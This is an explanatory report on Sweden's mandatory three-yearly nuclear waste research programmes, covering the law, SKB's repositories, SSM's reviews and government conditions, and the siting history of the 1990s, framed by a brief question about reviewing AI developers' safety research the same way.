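# Sweden's mandatory three-yearly research programmes for nuclear waste, and whether AI safety research could be reviewed the same way

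## Sweden's nuclear waste programme and the bodies that run and check it

Sweden's Nuclear Activities Act of 1984 makes companies with reactor licences responsible for disposing of their waste safely and for the research this requires. Every three years they must submit a programme for this research to the state. It is called the Fud programme in Swedish and the RD&D programme in English, both short for research, development and demonstration. The reactor companies jointly own the Swedish Nuclear Fuel and Waste Management Company (SKB), which writes the programme for them. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (SSM) reviews it and advises the government, which decides whether the companies have met their duty and may attach conditions to further research. SKB submitted the latest programme in September 2025.

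Nobody can run a repository for 100,000 years to see whether it works, so the state has to judge it from experiments, models and arguments, most of which come from the industry that wants the licence. Developers of advanced AI systems also research the safety of their own products, and outsiders have some of the same difficulty judging that research. This similarity is the reason to ask whether a review like Sweden's could work for AI.

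### The waste and the repositories

Sweden's twelve power reactors, at Barsebäck, Forsmark, Oskarshamn and Ringhals, started up between 1972 and 1985, and six have since closed, according to *Sweden's Eighth National Report under the Joint Convention* (Regeringskansliet, 2024), in which the Swedish Government Offices report to other states on the country's waste. The waste differs in how strongly it radiates, which determines how workers must handle it, and in how long it stays radioactive, which largely determines what kind of repository it needs.

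Very low-level waste, such as used protective clothing, paper and cables, goes into shallow burial sites at the plants. Its radioactivity falls to the level of the natural surroundings in about fifty years, according to SKB's *RD&D Programme 2010*. Low- and intermediate-level waste includes filters and replaced components from operation, and scrap metal and building materials from demolition. SKB classes it as short-lived if it contains only limited amounts of substances with half-lives above 31 years. Since 1988 the short-lived operational waste has gone to SFR, a repository near the Forsmark plant, beneath the Baltic Sea and about 60 metres of rock.

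Control rods and other parts from inside the reactor become long-lived waste, because neutron radiation turns stable elements in their steel into long-lived radioactive ones. In 2010, SKB put the total of such long-lived waste at about 10,000 cubic metres, against roughly 200,000 cubic metres of short-lived waste. Half of the long-lived waste came from the power plants, and the other half came from Studsvik, once the national centre for nuclear research, and from SVAFO, a company that looks after older waste. The long-lived waste has no repository yet, but SKB plans one called SFL.

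Spent nuclear fuel makes up a small fraction of the waste by volume but contains by far the most radioactivity. It keeps giving off heat after it leaves the reactor, so the plants send it by ship to Clab, an interim store at Oskarshamn, where eight metres of water above the fuel cool it and shield the staff. Sweden does not reprocess it. Under the Nuclear Activities Act, as amended in the official statute series, SFS (2026), spent fuel counts as nuclear material until it is in a repository, when it becomes nuclear waste.

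The figure of 100,000 years is roughly how long the fuel takes to become no more hazardous than the uranium ore it came from. Much of the initial radioactivity disappears within a few centuries, but plutonium and other heavy elements last far longer. Sweden may well see permafrost and ice sheets in that time. No authority or company can promise to guard the repositories for that long, so SKB requires them to work passively, without needing maintenance or monitoring after closure.

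SKB's disposal method, KBS-3, uses three barriers: canister, clay and rock. Each canister has a copper shell to resist corrosion and an iron insert to bear the mechanical load, and holds about two tonnes of fuel. SKB will fill and seal the canisters in an encapsulation plant next to Clab and ship them to Forsmark. There it will lower each one into a vertical hole in a tunnel floor, about 500 metres down, and surround it with bentonite, a clay that swells as it takes up water. The bentonite fills the gap around the canister and hinders groundwater from flowing past the copper. SKB will then fill the tunnels with clay and plug them. The bedrock shelters the repository from events at the surface, and if a canister leaks, the clay and rock slow the escape of radioactive substances. SKB plans to place 6,000 canisters with 12,000 tonnes of fuel in some 500 tunnels, according to the Government of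 Sweden's *Final disposal of spent nuclear fuel*. Building and filling the repository is planned to take about 70 years.

Each barrier raises questions that take decades of research, such as how fast copper corrodes in groundwater without oxygen, whether meltwater from an ice sheet can wash the clay away, and what an earthquake would do to a canister. SKB named copper corrosion and the processes that affect the clay as the key issues for its research after 2010. It has run full-scale trials in its own laboratories. The main one is the Äspö Hard Rock Laboratory near Oskarshamn, where SKB installed a prototype of the repository in 2001. After three decades, SKB is preparing to close the underground part of Äspö.

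### Who pays, who builds and who reviews

The reactor companies have the legal duty, but SKB carries it out. For much of its history SKB was a fairly small organisation that managed work done by others. It took over running Clab in 2007 and SFR in 2009, so one company now plans the research, applies for the licences and operates the facilities. It has also agreed by private contract to take waste from hospitals, industry and research, which the reactor companies have no statutory duty to accept.

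Fees on nuclear electricity pay for most of the waste programme. They go into the Nuclear Waste Fund, a segregated fund used for disposing of spent fuel and dismantling reactors, among other things. The reactor owners pay directly for the disposal of short-lived operational waste. Their parent companies must also pledge guarantees to cover fees not yet paid and any shortfall in the fund. Every three years, the state reviews whether the funding is adequate. The state bears final responsibility if all else fails, and a 2020 amendment to the law made clear that it takes over a repository after permanent closure.

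SSM was formed in 2008 to replace two authorities and combine their tasks. The Swedish Nuclear Power Inspectorate (SKI) had dealt with reactor and waste safety, and the Swedish Radiation Protection Authority (SSI) with radiation protection. Both had commented on the Fud programmes. SSM issues regulations, inspects facilities, examines safety reports and invites a wide range of consultation bodies (authorities, universities, municipalities and associations) to comment on each Fud programme. According to Regeringskansliet, a team of foreign regulators that visited in November 2022 judged SSM competent and independent, but the team's main worry was a shortage of qualified staff in certain key functions, including review and assessment and the oversight of waste disposal.

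For most of the programme's history, the government had a second source of advice in the Swedish National Council for Nuclear Waste, which brought together researchers from several disciplines. The council was founded in 1985 and reorganised in 1992 as an independent committee under the environment ministry. It wrote its own review of each research programme until it closed at the end of 2022.

Two municipalities host the facilities. Clab and the future encapsulation plant are sited in Oskarshamn, and SFR and the spent fuel repository in Östhammar, the municipality around Forsmark. SKB also considered Laxemar, in Oskarshamn, for the repository, but chose Forsmark in June 2009 because it judged the prospects for long-term safety to be better there. Both municipalities must adopt detailed plans and grant building permits before SKB can build. They also comment on its applications, and the government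 requires SKB to meet them every year, together with environmental organisations and government agencies.

### The programmes since 1986

A three-year rhythm from 1986 gives fourteen regular programmes up to 2025.

| Programme | Main subject |
|---|---|
| 1986, 1989, 1992, 1995, 1998 | Research and planning before the site investigations of the 2000s |
| 2001 | Methods for assessing long-term safety; research on slow processes in the repository |
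| 2004 | Manufacture and sealing of canisters, ahead of an application for the encapsulation plant |
| 2007 | Technology for the spent fuel repository, ahead of the licence applications |
| 2010 | Plans for the remaining facilities for low- and intermediate-level waste |
| 2013, 2016, 2019 | Continued research while the authorities examined the licence applications |
| 2022 | Research and technology development alongside the building of the repositories |
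| 2025 | Activities that still lack a licence, above all SFL |

Regeringskansliet calls the 2022 programme the thirteenth, which fits the three-year rhythm, but SKB (2022) presented it as the seventeenth, and SKB presented the 2025 programme as the eighteenth. SKB does not explain the four extra programmes in its announcements. Supplements probably account for part of the difference. SKB supplemented the 1998 programme, and it published its supplement to the 2007 programme as a separate report, *Komplettering av Fud-program 2007. Loma-programmet och alternativa slutförvaringsmetoder* (2009).

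The second of these supplements came at the end of a long exchange about planning. SKI and SSI had found the 2001 programme unclear about the remaining stages of the work, and the government asked for a plan of action. SKB delivered one in 2004, which SKI called incomplete and poorly structured. The 2007 programme concentrated on spent fuel, and the government then required supplementary accounts of SFL, SFR, decommissioning and alternative disposal methods. SKB submitted them in March 2009. SSM thought they fell short in some areas but asked for nothing more, and the 2010 programme set out the plans for SFR and SFL more fully. This is SKB's own account, and it concerns what SKB had to write down. It is harder to establish whether reviews also produced steering, meaning a lasting change in research that SKB had not already planned.

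The government ruled on the 2022 programme on 20 December 2023, fifteen months after SKB submitted it. It found that the programme met the requirements of the Act and imposed three conditions, reproduced in SSM's review of the 2025 programme, *Granskning och utvärdering av Fud-program 2025* (2026). SKB had to ask SSM how to report research for facilities that already had a licence, keep describing its plans for preserving information about the repositories, and carefully consider the other comments from SSM and the Council. On 27 March 2026, in *Fud-program 2025* (2026), SSM advised the government to accept the 2025 programme too, with a new condition about SFL.

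### Where each repository stands

A Swedish repository needs a licence under the Nuclear Activities Act and a permit under the Environmental Code from the Land and Environment Court. The government granted the licence in these cases. In the stepwise review that follows the licence, SKB must obtain SSM's approval of successive safety reports before it starts construction, before trial operation and before routine operation.

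SKB applied to build the spent fuel repository on 16 March 2011. In January 2018, the government received the application with opinions from SSM and the court. SSM recommended granting the licence and leaving certain details to the stepwise review. The court wanted further clarification first. SKB supplied more material in 2019, particularly on the strength of the copper canister. On 27 January 2022, the government granted the licence for the repository and the encapsulation plant.

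The environmental permit followed on 24 October 2024. Despite appeals, SKB broke ground on 15 January 2025, because the court had allowed it to start some work at once. The Supreme Court let the permit stand in October 2025, according to *Aktuellt i slutförvarsfrågan* (2026) from the host municipality, Östhammars kommun. So far SKB has worked only above ground, clearing forest, preparing a place for the excavated rock, and building a water treatment plant and a bridge for the canisters. It has hired the contractor Implenia for the first underground section, according to Radwaste Solutions' *Sweden's SKB awards early contract for repository construction* (2025).

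SKB may not excavate rock until SSM has approved the preliminary safety report it submitted in January 2025. That review was still pending on 28 April 2026. By then SSM had circulated draft conditions that it wanted in force before its decision, mostly about how SKB should investigate the rock, adapt the repository to it and choose certain materials. Östhammars kommun expects that the first canister can be placed in the repository about ten years after excavation begins.

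The extension of SFR is further along. It will raise the capacity from 63,000 to 180,000 cubic metres, mainly for waste from dismantled reactors. The government licensed it on 22 December 2021, the environmental permit came a year later, and SSM approved the safety report on 27 November 2024 (*Godkännande av SKB:s preliminära säkerhetsredovisning och beslut om ytterligare villkor*, 2024). Blasting began in January 2025, and by March 2026 the excavation had reached repository depth. However, SKB may not build the most demanding rock vault, which is for intermediate-level waste, until SSM has approved a detailed design.

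SFL has neither a licence nor a site. The current concept has two sections, one with a concrete barrier for metal parts from the power plants and one with a bentonite barrier for older waste. SKB presented an evaluation of the concept's long-term safety in 2019. In 2010, SKB had expected to apply for a licence in about 2030 and open the repository around 2045. SSM now wants firmer plans for the technical design, a strategy and criteria for finding a site, and progress on rules for which waste SFL may accept. It also wants SKB to aim for a repository that can take the long-lived waste from the last reactors directly, without years of interim storage. As the last facility without a licence, SFL will be the focus of SSM's reviews of the coming Fud programmes.

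## What the law requires and how a programme is reviewed

Section 10 of the Nuclear Activities Act requires licence holders to dispose of their waste safely. Section 11 requires the reactor companies to do the research needed for disposal, and section 12 requires them to submit a programme for that research, called the Fud programme, every three years. When SSM reviews the programme, it checks whether the companies are on course to dispose of the waste as section 10 requires, and it treats the research as a means to that end.

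### Who has to do what

Section 10 applies to everyone with a licence for nuclear activities, including the operators of research reactors as well as the power companies. Its present wording dates from a reform of 1 August 2017. The bill, Regeringen's *Ökad kärnsäkerhet* (2017), sets out the two duties that matter here. Under item 3, licence holders must take the measures needed to safely manage and dispose of their waste and any nuclear material they will not use again. Item 4 concerns the decommissioning and dismantling of their facilities, and applies until all the waste is in a permanently sealed repository. Texts from before 2017 number these duties 2 and 3, as does the unofficial English translation, *The Act on Nuclear Activities (1984:3)*.

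Under section 14, a company's duties under section 10 remain until it has fulfilled them, even if its licence expires or the state revokes it. Only the government, or an authority it appoints, can grant an exemption. The most recent amendment to section 14 is in Svensk författningssamling's *Lag om ändring i lagen (1984:3) om kärnteknisk verksamhet* (2026).

Section 11 is narrower and makes companies licensed to possess or operate a nuclear power reactor responsible for the comprehensive research and development needed to fulfil items 3 and 4 of section 10. Those items concern waste and dismantling, so the duty does not include research on how to run a reactor safely. There is disagreement about what "comprehensive" means, mainly about how much work SKB must do on methods other than KBS-3.

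The words "possess or operate" keep companies with closed reactors under the duty. Barsebäck Kraft, for example, has shut down both its reactors but remains a licence holder. If a company lost its last reactor licence, however, section 14 would preserve only its duties under section 10. The company would still have to dispose of its waste, but on the wording of the Act it would no longer have to do research or submit a programme.

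Under section 12, the reactor companies must draw up the programme in consultation with one another or have someone else do it, so SKB can write it for all of them. The programme must give an overview of all the measures that may become necessary and describe in more detail those the companies intend to take within a period of at least six years.

Because the detailed plan covers six years and a new one is due every three, SKB plans most years twice. The 2022 programme concentrated on 2023 to 2028, according to SKB, and the programme submitted in 2025 covers the six years after 2025. Reviewers therefore saw plans for 2026 to 2028 in both programmes, the second time shortly before the work was due. If they object to the first version, SKB has time to change the second.

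Section 13 also requires licence holders to pay for everything in sections 10 to 12 and to keep an organisation with enough money and staff to do it. Under section 5 a of the Act, the state may let someone store or dispose of foreign nuclear waste in Sweden only for extraordinary reasons, and only if this does not hamper the programme.

These rules suit a few companies that have run reactors for decades and own SKB together. New reactors may bring new owners and new kinds of fuel, so a government inquiry, Kärnkraftsprövningsutredningen, had to work out how to adapt the waste system to them, including how different companies could be responsible for the research. It presented its proposals for a single system in October 2025, in Statens offentliga utredningar's *Ny kärnkraft* (2025).

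### Why the law asks for a programme

Swedish lawyers often interpret a statute through its preparatory works, the bill and committee reports behind it. Ingvar Persson, then chief lawyer at SKI, recommended this for the Nuclear Activities Act in his foreword to Blomstrand's *Svensk kärnenergi* (2005), a history of the legislation. He argued that the safest reading follows the legislature's purposes. The law that the Act replaced explains much about those purposes.

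Until 1984, the Conditions Act allowed owners to load fuel into a new reactor only if they had shown how and where "completely safe" final disposal could take place. The state applied this rule only once, to the applications for Ringhals 3 and Forsmark 1, according to *SKIs och regeringens ställningstaganden till SKBs forsknings- och utvecklingsprogram* (Löfgren and Andersson, 1998), a report for SKI. The industry proposed KBS-1, a method for reprocessed waste. In October 1978, the government found that nobody had shown there was a large enough body of suitable rock at a depth of 500 metres. In June 1979, after more geological work, the government allowed both reactors to load fuel. Löfgren and Andersson write that the industry prepared its case and SKI reviewed it in a heated political climate and on a forced schedule.

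The 1984 Act no longer required complete proof. A reactor owner had to show that an acceptable method of disposal existed and present a programme for the remaining research. Forsmark 3 and Oskarshamn 3 were the first reactors under the new rule. The applicants relied on the 1983 KBS-3 report for the method and on SKB (1984) for the programme. SKB (1984) may be one of the extra programmes in SKB's own count. In effect, the state let the reactors start before the disposal research was complete, on condition that the research continued. The licensing rule later lapsed because no more reactors were waiting to load fuel, but the duty to submit a programme every three years remained.

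The legislation also aims for openness. In its opinion on the 2025 programme, SSM wrote that SKB's account provides the intended openness and insight into SKB's plans, and the government had said the same about the 2022 programme. On this view, a programme has some value even if the review changes nothing in it, because municipalities, researchers and critics learn what SKB intends to do while there is still time to object.

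### What follows a breach

If a company neglects its duties, section 18 allows SSM to issue the orders needed to make the licence holder comply with the Act and with any conditions. This wording took effect on 1 August 2026 and appears in a later amending act in Svensk författningssamling (2026). If the company still does not act, SSM may take the measure itself and charge the company for it. In principle, SSM could commission a study that SKB had refused to do and bill the reactor companies. Section 22 also allows conditional fines for breaches of sections 10 to 12, so SSM can attach a sum to an order that the company has to pay if it fails to comply.

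The heaviest consequence is loss of the reactor licence. Under section 15, the licensing body may revoke a licence for a breach of section 11 or 12 only if there are extraordinary safety reasons. For a breach of section 13, which covers money and organisation, it is enough that the failure matters significantly for safety. On paper, a company that underfunds and understaffs its waste research therefore runs a greater risk of losing its licence than one that does the wrong research. Revocation would be an odd remedy in either case, because it would stop the reactor whose electricity brings in the fees, while the existing waste would still need a repository.

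Criminal liability follows a similar pattern. Under section 25, a person who violates items 1 to 4 of section 10 deliberately or through gross negligence faces a fine or up to two years in prison. Section 25 does not list sections 11 and 12, so poor research or a late programme is not in itself a crime. However, the same penalty applies to anyone who disregards a condition imposed under the Act, even through ordinary negligence. The wording covers the conditions that the government attaches to a Fud programme. A condition therefore carries a stronger sanction than the duty it comes from, if it is precise enough for someone to prove a breach.

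Under section 27, anyone who gives the supervisory authority incorrect information, deliberately or through gross negligence, risks a fine or up to six months in prison.

### What SSM reviews, and by what test

The details of the review are in the 1984 ordinance on nuclear activities. Section 25 makes September the month of submission. Section 26 requires SSM to review and evaluate four matters:

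- planned research and development
- research results that SKB reports
- alternative methods of handling and disposal
- the measures that the companies intend to take

Löfgren and Andersson gave the same list in 1998, so the content of the review has stayed the same, though different bodies have carried it out. The National Board for Spent Nuclear Fuel (SKN) reviewed the 1986 and 1989 programmes, with SKI as an important consultation body. SKI reviewed the programmes from 1992 until SSM replaced it and took over the task.

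The list requires SSM to review both what SKB has found and what it plans to do next, which in principle lets SSM check whether earlier plans produced anything. SSM does not treat the four matters at equal length. In its opinion on the 2025 programme, it refers to two chapters of its review report for the planned research and the results, and to the main sections for the intended measures. It gives no such reference for alternative methods, and no heading in the report names them. This is less surprising now that the government has licensed KBS-3, but the ordinance still lists alternatives among the four matters.

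SSM says the main purpose of the review is to judge whether the planned measures make it likely that the reactor companies will meet their general duties under section 10. It calls the process a strategic tool, mainly for reviewing activities that are still under development. Nobody can observe whether the companies have met these duties until the last repository is closed, so SSM has to forecast the outcome of work that will last for most of this century.

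In practice SSM splits the forecast into two questions, whether the research is comprehensive enough and whether the planned measures are fit for purpose. For the 2025 programme, it concluded that both were sufficient to satisfy sections 10 and 11, and inferred from this that the companies also complied with section 12. A programme can pass this test with obvious weaknesses. SSM found that SKB needed to say considerably more about SFL, and some consultation bodies thought the whole programme had too little detail, but neither point led SSM to advise rejection. Because the threshold is so low, any pressure on SKB has to come mostly from the conditions and comments that accompany an approval.

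### The government's power to set conditions

Only the government, not SSM, can impose conditions on the programme. Section 12 links these conditions to the programme's review, so the government can normally set them only once every three years, and they must concern further research and development. By contrast, section 8 lets the state add a safety condition to a licence at any time while the licence is valid. After the government has licensed a facility, the state can also require research through the licence, and SSM then supervises that requirement in the same way as other licence conditions.

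The three conditions the government set in December 2023 show how gently it can use section 12. None of them required SKB to do a particular experiment or reach a particular result. SKB's English announcement described the first condition, on asking SSM for advice, as a mandate to obtain SSM's views before future programmes, but the condition applied only to the 2025 programme and to how SKB should present certain research.

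SSM later found that SKB had met the conditions and had, in all essentials, taken SSM's and the Council's comments into account. That finding is weaker evidence of influence than it may sound, because a company can consider a comment carefully, reject it, and still comply.

For the 2025 programme, SSM proposed a more demanding condition, under which SKB would have to consult SSM about SFL before the 2028 programme and present its plans for the design, the site and the acceptance of waste during that consultation. SSM could check whether SKB had presented these plans, although the condition would not settle what they should contain. SSM proposed that the government only urge the companies to take the other comments in its review into account, whereas the government's 2023 decision had made careful consideration a condition.

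Outsiders have little recourse if they think the government has asked for too little. The appeal rules that took effect on 17 June 2026 cover only decisions under the Act that the government did not make. Environmental associations may appeal against licences and licence conditions, but again only when the government did not make the decision. Critics of a Fud programme therefore have to make their case during SSM's consultation, before the government decides.

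### The 2025 programme from start to finish

A cycle begins with the decision on the previous programme. The government ruled on the 2022 programme on 20 December 2023, which left SKB 21 months to prepare the next one and to ask SSM for the advice that the first condition required. SKB submitted the 2025 programme on 30 September 2025. It has five chapters: an introduction, a description of the waste system, a plan for carrying out the work, further research and development, and an account of SKB's working methods, skills and resources.

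SSM sent the programme to about 50 organisations and gave them until 31 December 2025 to comment. By then 30 had replied, but 10 of those said they had no comments. The outside scrutiny therefore depended on about 20 organisations, two in five of those invited, with the time and knowledge to read a technical programme within three months.

Meanwhile SSM did its own review, for which a case officer and a working group of eleven produced a 74-page report. The report starts with the programme as a whole and the timetable for the facilities, has a separate chapter on SFL, and then covers the research by subject. The subjects include how spent fuel dissolves, how canisters corrode, how the clay changes before and after it becomes saturated with water, how groundwater moves through fractures, future climates, and the preservation of knowledge across generations. SSM summarised the consultation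 replies beside the relevant sections.

On 27 March 2026, SSM's director general, Michael Knochenhauer, approved the opinion to the government. The review report and a compilation of the replies accompanied it, and SKB and the reactor companies received copies. The government approved the continuation of the programme on 18 June 2026, according to its press release (Regeringen 2026).

| Step | 2022 programme | 2025 programme |
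|---|---|---|
| SKB submits the programme | September 2022 | 30 September 2025 |
| SSM gives its opinion | March 2023 | 27 March 2026 |
| The government decides | 20 December 2023 | 18 June 2026 |
| SKB's next programme is due | September 2025 | September 2028 |

SSM took about six months both times. The government took about nine months over the 2022 programme and less than three over its successor. A decision that comes fifteen months after submission can be less useful, because a good part of the planned work is already under way and SKB has little more than half the cycle left to respond. After the faster decision of 2026, SKB has 27 months before the next programme is due.

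### How the programme differs from applications, safety reports and cost reports

SKB submits several large documents to the state, and approval of one does not carry over to the others.

| Document | Question for the state | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fud programme | Are the reactor companies likely to meet their duties under section 10? | The government, after SSM's opinion |
| Licence application | May the company build and run this facility at this site? | The government or an authority that it appoints |
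| Safety report | Does the facility meet the safety requirements for its next stage? | SSM |
| Cost report | How much must the reactor owners pay in fees and pledge as security? | The government, after a proposal from the National Debt Office |

A successful licence application gives the company a right to go ahead with a particular facility, but the Fud programme gives SKB no such right. The government repeatedly accepted programmes built around KBS-3 long before it licensed the repository in 2022, and it remained free to refuse the licence. Under the rules of June 2026, an authority now grants the licence for any nuclear facility that the government has already approved under a separate act.

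A safety report has to meet a stricter standard than a programme. In the stepwise review, SSM checks whether the facility meets the requirements. SSM said in its review of the 2025 programme that it was not taking a position in advance on any of these cases. The Act contains another periodic duty that is easy to confuse with the programme. Under section 10 a, holders of licences for nuclear facilities must make an overall assessment of safety and radiation protection at least every ten years, taking into account developments in science and technology. That assessment covers an existing facility, while much of the Fud programme covers work that SKB has yet to do.

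Research can fall under either regime. SSM's regulations require a licence holder to do the research needed to keep its facility safe, and other regulations cover safety after a repository closes. Section 11 covers the research needed to develop and put in place the rest of the waste system. SSM places the Fud programme under section 11, so it accepts a broader, less detailed account of facilities that already have a licence.

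The cost report has the closest practical link to the programme. SKB's *Plan 2025* (2025) is the latest in a series that began in 1982. SKB submits it to the National Debt Office under a separate law on financing nuclear waste. The Debt Office calculates the fees and guarantees and proposes them to the government, which sets them for three calendar years at a time, in this case 2027 to 2029. Companies with working reactors pay a fee for each kilowatt-hour of electricity they deliver. Barsebäck Kraft, which no longer produces electricity, pays an annual sum.

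SKB puts the remaining base cost from 2027 onwards at 151.0 billion kronor, in January 2025 prices. This is the expected cost of managing and disposing of the waste that the fees cover, dismantling the facilities and doing the necessary research. SKB based the estimate on the activities planned in the 2025 Fud programme, adjusted as the financing rules require. For example, it had to assume that each reactor would run for 50 years, although the owners plan to run the youngest ones for 60. The Debt Office then adds the state's costs, such as research, licensing and supervision, so the reactor owners also pay for part of the scrutiny they receive.

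The fees therefore depend on the research plan. If a condition requires SKB to do more research, the cost should appear in a later estimate, and the reactor owners will have to cover it. But the cost estimate and the research programme are due in September of the same year, so SKB calculates the costs from a programme that SSM has not yet reviewed. A change from the review may take three years to affect the fees.

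By SKB's own account, the Debt Office's review has also had some influence. SKB attributes much of the development of its calculation methods since 2022 to the office's comments on the previous report. It made changes in several cases and left other points for further investigation. This is a small example, since changing a calculation method costs far less than starting a new line of experiments.

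### Finland, France and the United States

Finland has the closest equivalent. Under its Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, companies responsible for nuclear waste submit a programme every three years, with detailed plans for the next three years and an outline for the three after that. The programme goes to the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, which asks the Finnish radiation safety authority, STUK, for an opinion. The ministry can decide the principles the companies must follow in managing their waste, a power that in Sweden belongs to the government as a whole. The duty may change, since Finlands regering's *Regeringens proposition till riksdagen med förslag till kärnenergilag* (2025) proposes a complete rewrite of the law.

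France and the United States rely on standing panels of experts. France's National Evaluation Commission, set up under a 1991 law, assesses radioactive waste research every year and reports to parliament. It cannot order the national waste agency, Andra, or other research bodies to change their work. Parliament has instead set the main lines of research and their deadlines by law.

Congress created the US Nuclear Waste Technical Review Board in 1987 to evaluate the scientific and technical validity of the Department of Energy's work on spent fuel and high-level waste. The board reports to Congress and the Secretary of Energy. The department may decline the board's recommendations, and only the department's leadership or Congress can order it to change course. SSM also only gives advice on a research programme, but it advises a government that must then rule on the programme, and the reactor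 companies are legally required to follow any conditions in that ruling.

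## Government conditions and the search for a repository site, 1992 to 2001

Between 1993 and 2000 the government twice accepted a Fud programme but ordered SKB to supplement it, mainly with a fuller account of how it would choose a site for the spent fuel repository. SKB complied both times. In 2002 it started site investigations, with test drilling, at Forsmark and at Simpevarp, the area around the Oskarshamn nuclear plant. The two orders are the clearest cases where the government may have steered SKB's work, but SKB also had its own reasons to do much of what the government asked.

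### A test for steering

Participants' opinions are a weak guide to whether a review changed anything. Shortly before the Council closed, it commissioned the consultancy Oxford Research to evaluate its work since 2009. For the evaluation, *Utredning av Kärnavfallsrådet*, Grauers Berggren, Fabricius and colleagues (2022) conducted 36 interviews with Council members, authorities, SKB, municipalities, environmental groups and researchers. Almost every group considered the Council's publications relevant, but the evaluators struggled to find concrete effects on the repository process. They recommended a further study of what would have happened without the Council.

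Nobody can rerun the Swedish programme without its reviews, but the dated programmes and decisions allow a rough test. A review probably steered SKB if:

- the request came before the change
- SKB had not already planned the change
- SKB's own documents cite the request
- the change lasted

If the change came before the reviewers asked for it, they only endorsed it. Even a change that came afterwards may not be an effect of their request, because reviewers often ask for the next step in a company's own plan. In October 1995, for example, SKB published *General Siting Study 95*, a nationwide survey of where a repository could go. Its foreword quotes a government decision from May of that year asking for such an account. The dates and the foreword alone would make the survey look like an effect of the decision, but SKB had already announced it in August 1994.

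The citation matters because it links the change to one of the several pressures that may act on a company at once. It is weak evidence on its own, since SKB has to show that it has complied and so has a strong reason to mention the government. Finally, a company can satisfy a reviewer with a single report and then carry on as before. A lasting change should be visible in later programmes or, better, in fieldwork.

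A change can meet all these conditions and still have been caused by something that influenced both SKB and its reviewers. The most likely such cause here is local resistance to drilling.

### The supplement to the 1992 programme

In its 1989 programme, SKB planned to choose the sites itself. According to Löfgren and Andersson, SKB intended to select three candidate sites from its own material in 1992, announce them, and inform the landowners, neighbours and municipalities. It would then investigate all three sites and dig shafts and tunnels at two. SKI wanted to start with more possible sites and narrow them down gradually. In December 1990, the government asked for the public to have good insight into the selection.

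The September 1992 programme contained a different plan. SKB would study general conditions across the country while carrying out feasibility studies in interested municipalities. A feasibility study covers rock, transport, land use and the local economy, mostly from existing information. SKB would then drill at two sites and excavate to repository depth at one. It informed every municipality in Sweden about the work in October 1992, according to *Lokalisering av slutförvaret för använt kärnbränsle* (Johansson 2006), a history that SKB commissioned.

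The new plan left a good deal open. SKB listed legal, scientific, technical, social and political conditions for a site without ranking them, and did not say how many municipalities it wanted to study. SKI and the Council accepted the main strategy, but the authorities criticised several unclear points. On 16 December 1993, the government found that the programme met the requirements of the Act and ordered a supplement on four matters:

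- criteria and methods for selecting suitable sites
- a programme for specifying the design of the encapsulation plant and the repository
- a programme for SKB's safety assessments
- an analysis of how each measure and decision would affect later ones

SKB delivered the supplement, *Treatment and final disposal of nuclear waste* (1994), eight months later. It sorted the siting factors into safety, technology, land and environment, and societal aspects, and put safety first. It also named conditions that could make SKB abandon a site during investigation, such as groundwater containing oxygen, valuable ores, closely spaced fracture zones that carry water, or rock with extreme mechanical properties. Outsiders can hold SKB to such a list by comparing it with what the drilling finds.

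Under the supplement, SKB would also carry out feasibility studies in five to ten municipalities, and two studies were already under way. It would report the general studies before selecting the first site for drilling, and all the feasibility studies before selecting the second.

SKB said early decisions could bind later ones in two ways, by physically changing the waste and by tying up money. It would not change the waste until encapsulation began, in 2007 at the earliest, but by then it would have invested about 4 billion kronor. SKB estimated that retrieving the roughly 400 canisters in the repository's first stage would cost 600 million kronor. Turning back would therefore remain technically possible for a long time but become steadily more expensive.

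On 18 May 1995, the government made SKB's factors and criteria the starting point for the rest of the siting work. It said that an application to build the repository should show feasibility studies at five to ten places and site investigations at two or more, with reasons for the choice. In the same decision, it assigned the county administrative boards to coordinate contacts between SKB, authorities and municipalities.

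This first order has a mixed record on the test. The feasibility studies fail it because they were already part of the 1992 programme. SKB's record of contacts with Storuman, the northern municipality where it did the first study, begins in October 1992, fourteen months before the order. Even the criteria were not entirely new. SKB's *Siting of a deep repository*, a background report to the 1992 programme, already had a chapter on them.

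SKB wrote down firmer criteria and a definite scale for the search after the government's order, which the "Government-requested supplement" quotes. In *RD&D-Programme 95*, SKB coordinated its development work as described in the supplement. It was still using this approach at the end of 2000, when it wrote that the supplement had presented the siting requirements more clearly than before. It also called the 1995 decision an important milestone.

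SKB itself had planned five to ten feasibility studies, and the government made that plan a requirement. This mattered once municipalities began to refuse. Storuman voted against further participation in a referendum in 1995, and Malå did the same in 1997. Without the requirement, SKB might have been tempted to make do with the few municipalities that remained. Instead, its 1998 programme described starting more feasibility studies as an important part of the work, and it eventually completed eight. The main effect of the review was probably to hold SKB to its own plan.

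The review of the 1989 programme had a clearer effect on the repository plan. The National Board for Spent Nuclear Fuel suggested a demonstration plant for 5 to 10 per cent of the fuel, and in December 1990 the government asked SKB to look into the idea. In the 1992 programme, SKB proposed building the repository in two stages, with 5 to 10 per cent of the fuel in the first. Löfgren and Andersson treat the board's suggestion as the forerunner of this plan. SKB still held to the plan in December 2000. SKI had warned that people might mistake a demonstration for proof of long-term safety, which a few years of operation cannot provide.

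### The supplement to the 1998 programme

By 1998, SKB's most important goal was to start site investigations in at least two places. *RD&D-Programme 98* explained how SKB intended to choose them and came with separate reports on the disposal system, alternative methods and criteria for evaluating sites.

SKI and SSI both regarded KBS-3 as the most suitable method, but they wanted SKB to explain more clearly and logically why it had chosen it. In its evaluation of the programme, SKI proposed that no site investigation should begin until the government had approved further material. According to SKI's summary of the consultation replies, SSI also wanted a checkpoint before SKB chose the sites. It suggested a supplementary programme, a broad consultation and then a government decision.

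These proposals would add a step that was not in the law. In a 1997 paper, SKB had described the decision to start site investigations as important in practice but not in law. By the time SKB applied for a licence, it would have spent years and a lot of money on a few sites. A checkpoint before the drilling would let the government object while SKB could still choose other sites at moderate cost.

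On 24 January 2000, the government found that the programme met the law and set conditions for the continued research. SKB had to extend its analysis of alternatives to KBS-3, mainly by describing what would happen if nobody built a repository and what research a fair comparison with deep boreholes would need. It also had to present "an integrated evaluation of completed feasibility studies" and other material for choosing sites, and "a clear programme for site investigations". SKB had to consult municipalities, county administrative boards and authorities while preparing these accounts, and report on the consultations.

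SKB told SKI in February how it would proceed and submitted the supplement on 13 December 2000. SKB's *Integrated account of method, site selection and programme* (2000) quotes the conditions and gives SKB's response to each. SKB compared eight siting alternatives in five municipalities. All of them met the safety requirements that SKB could check without drilling, but it did not know enough about the rock to rank them by safety.

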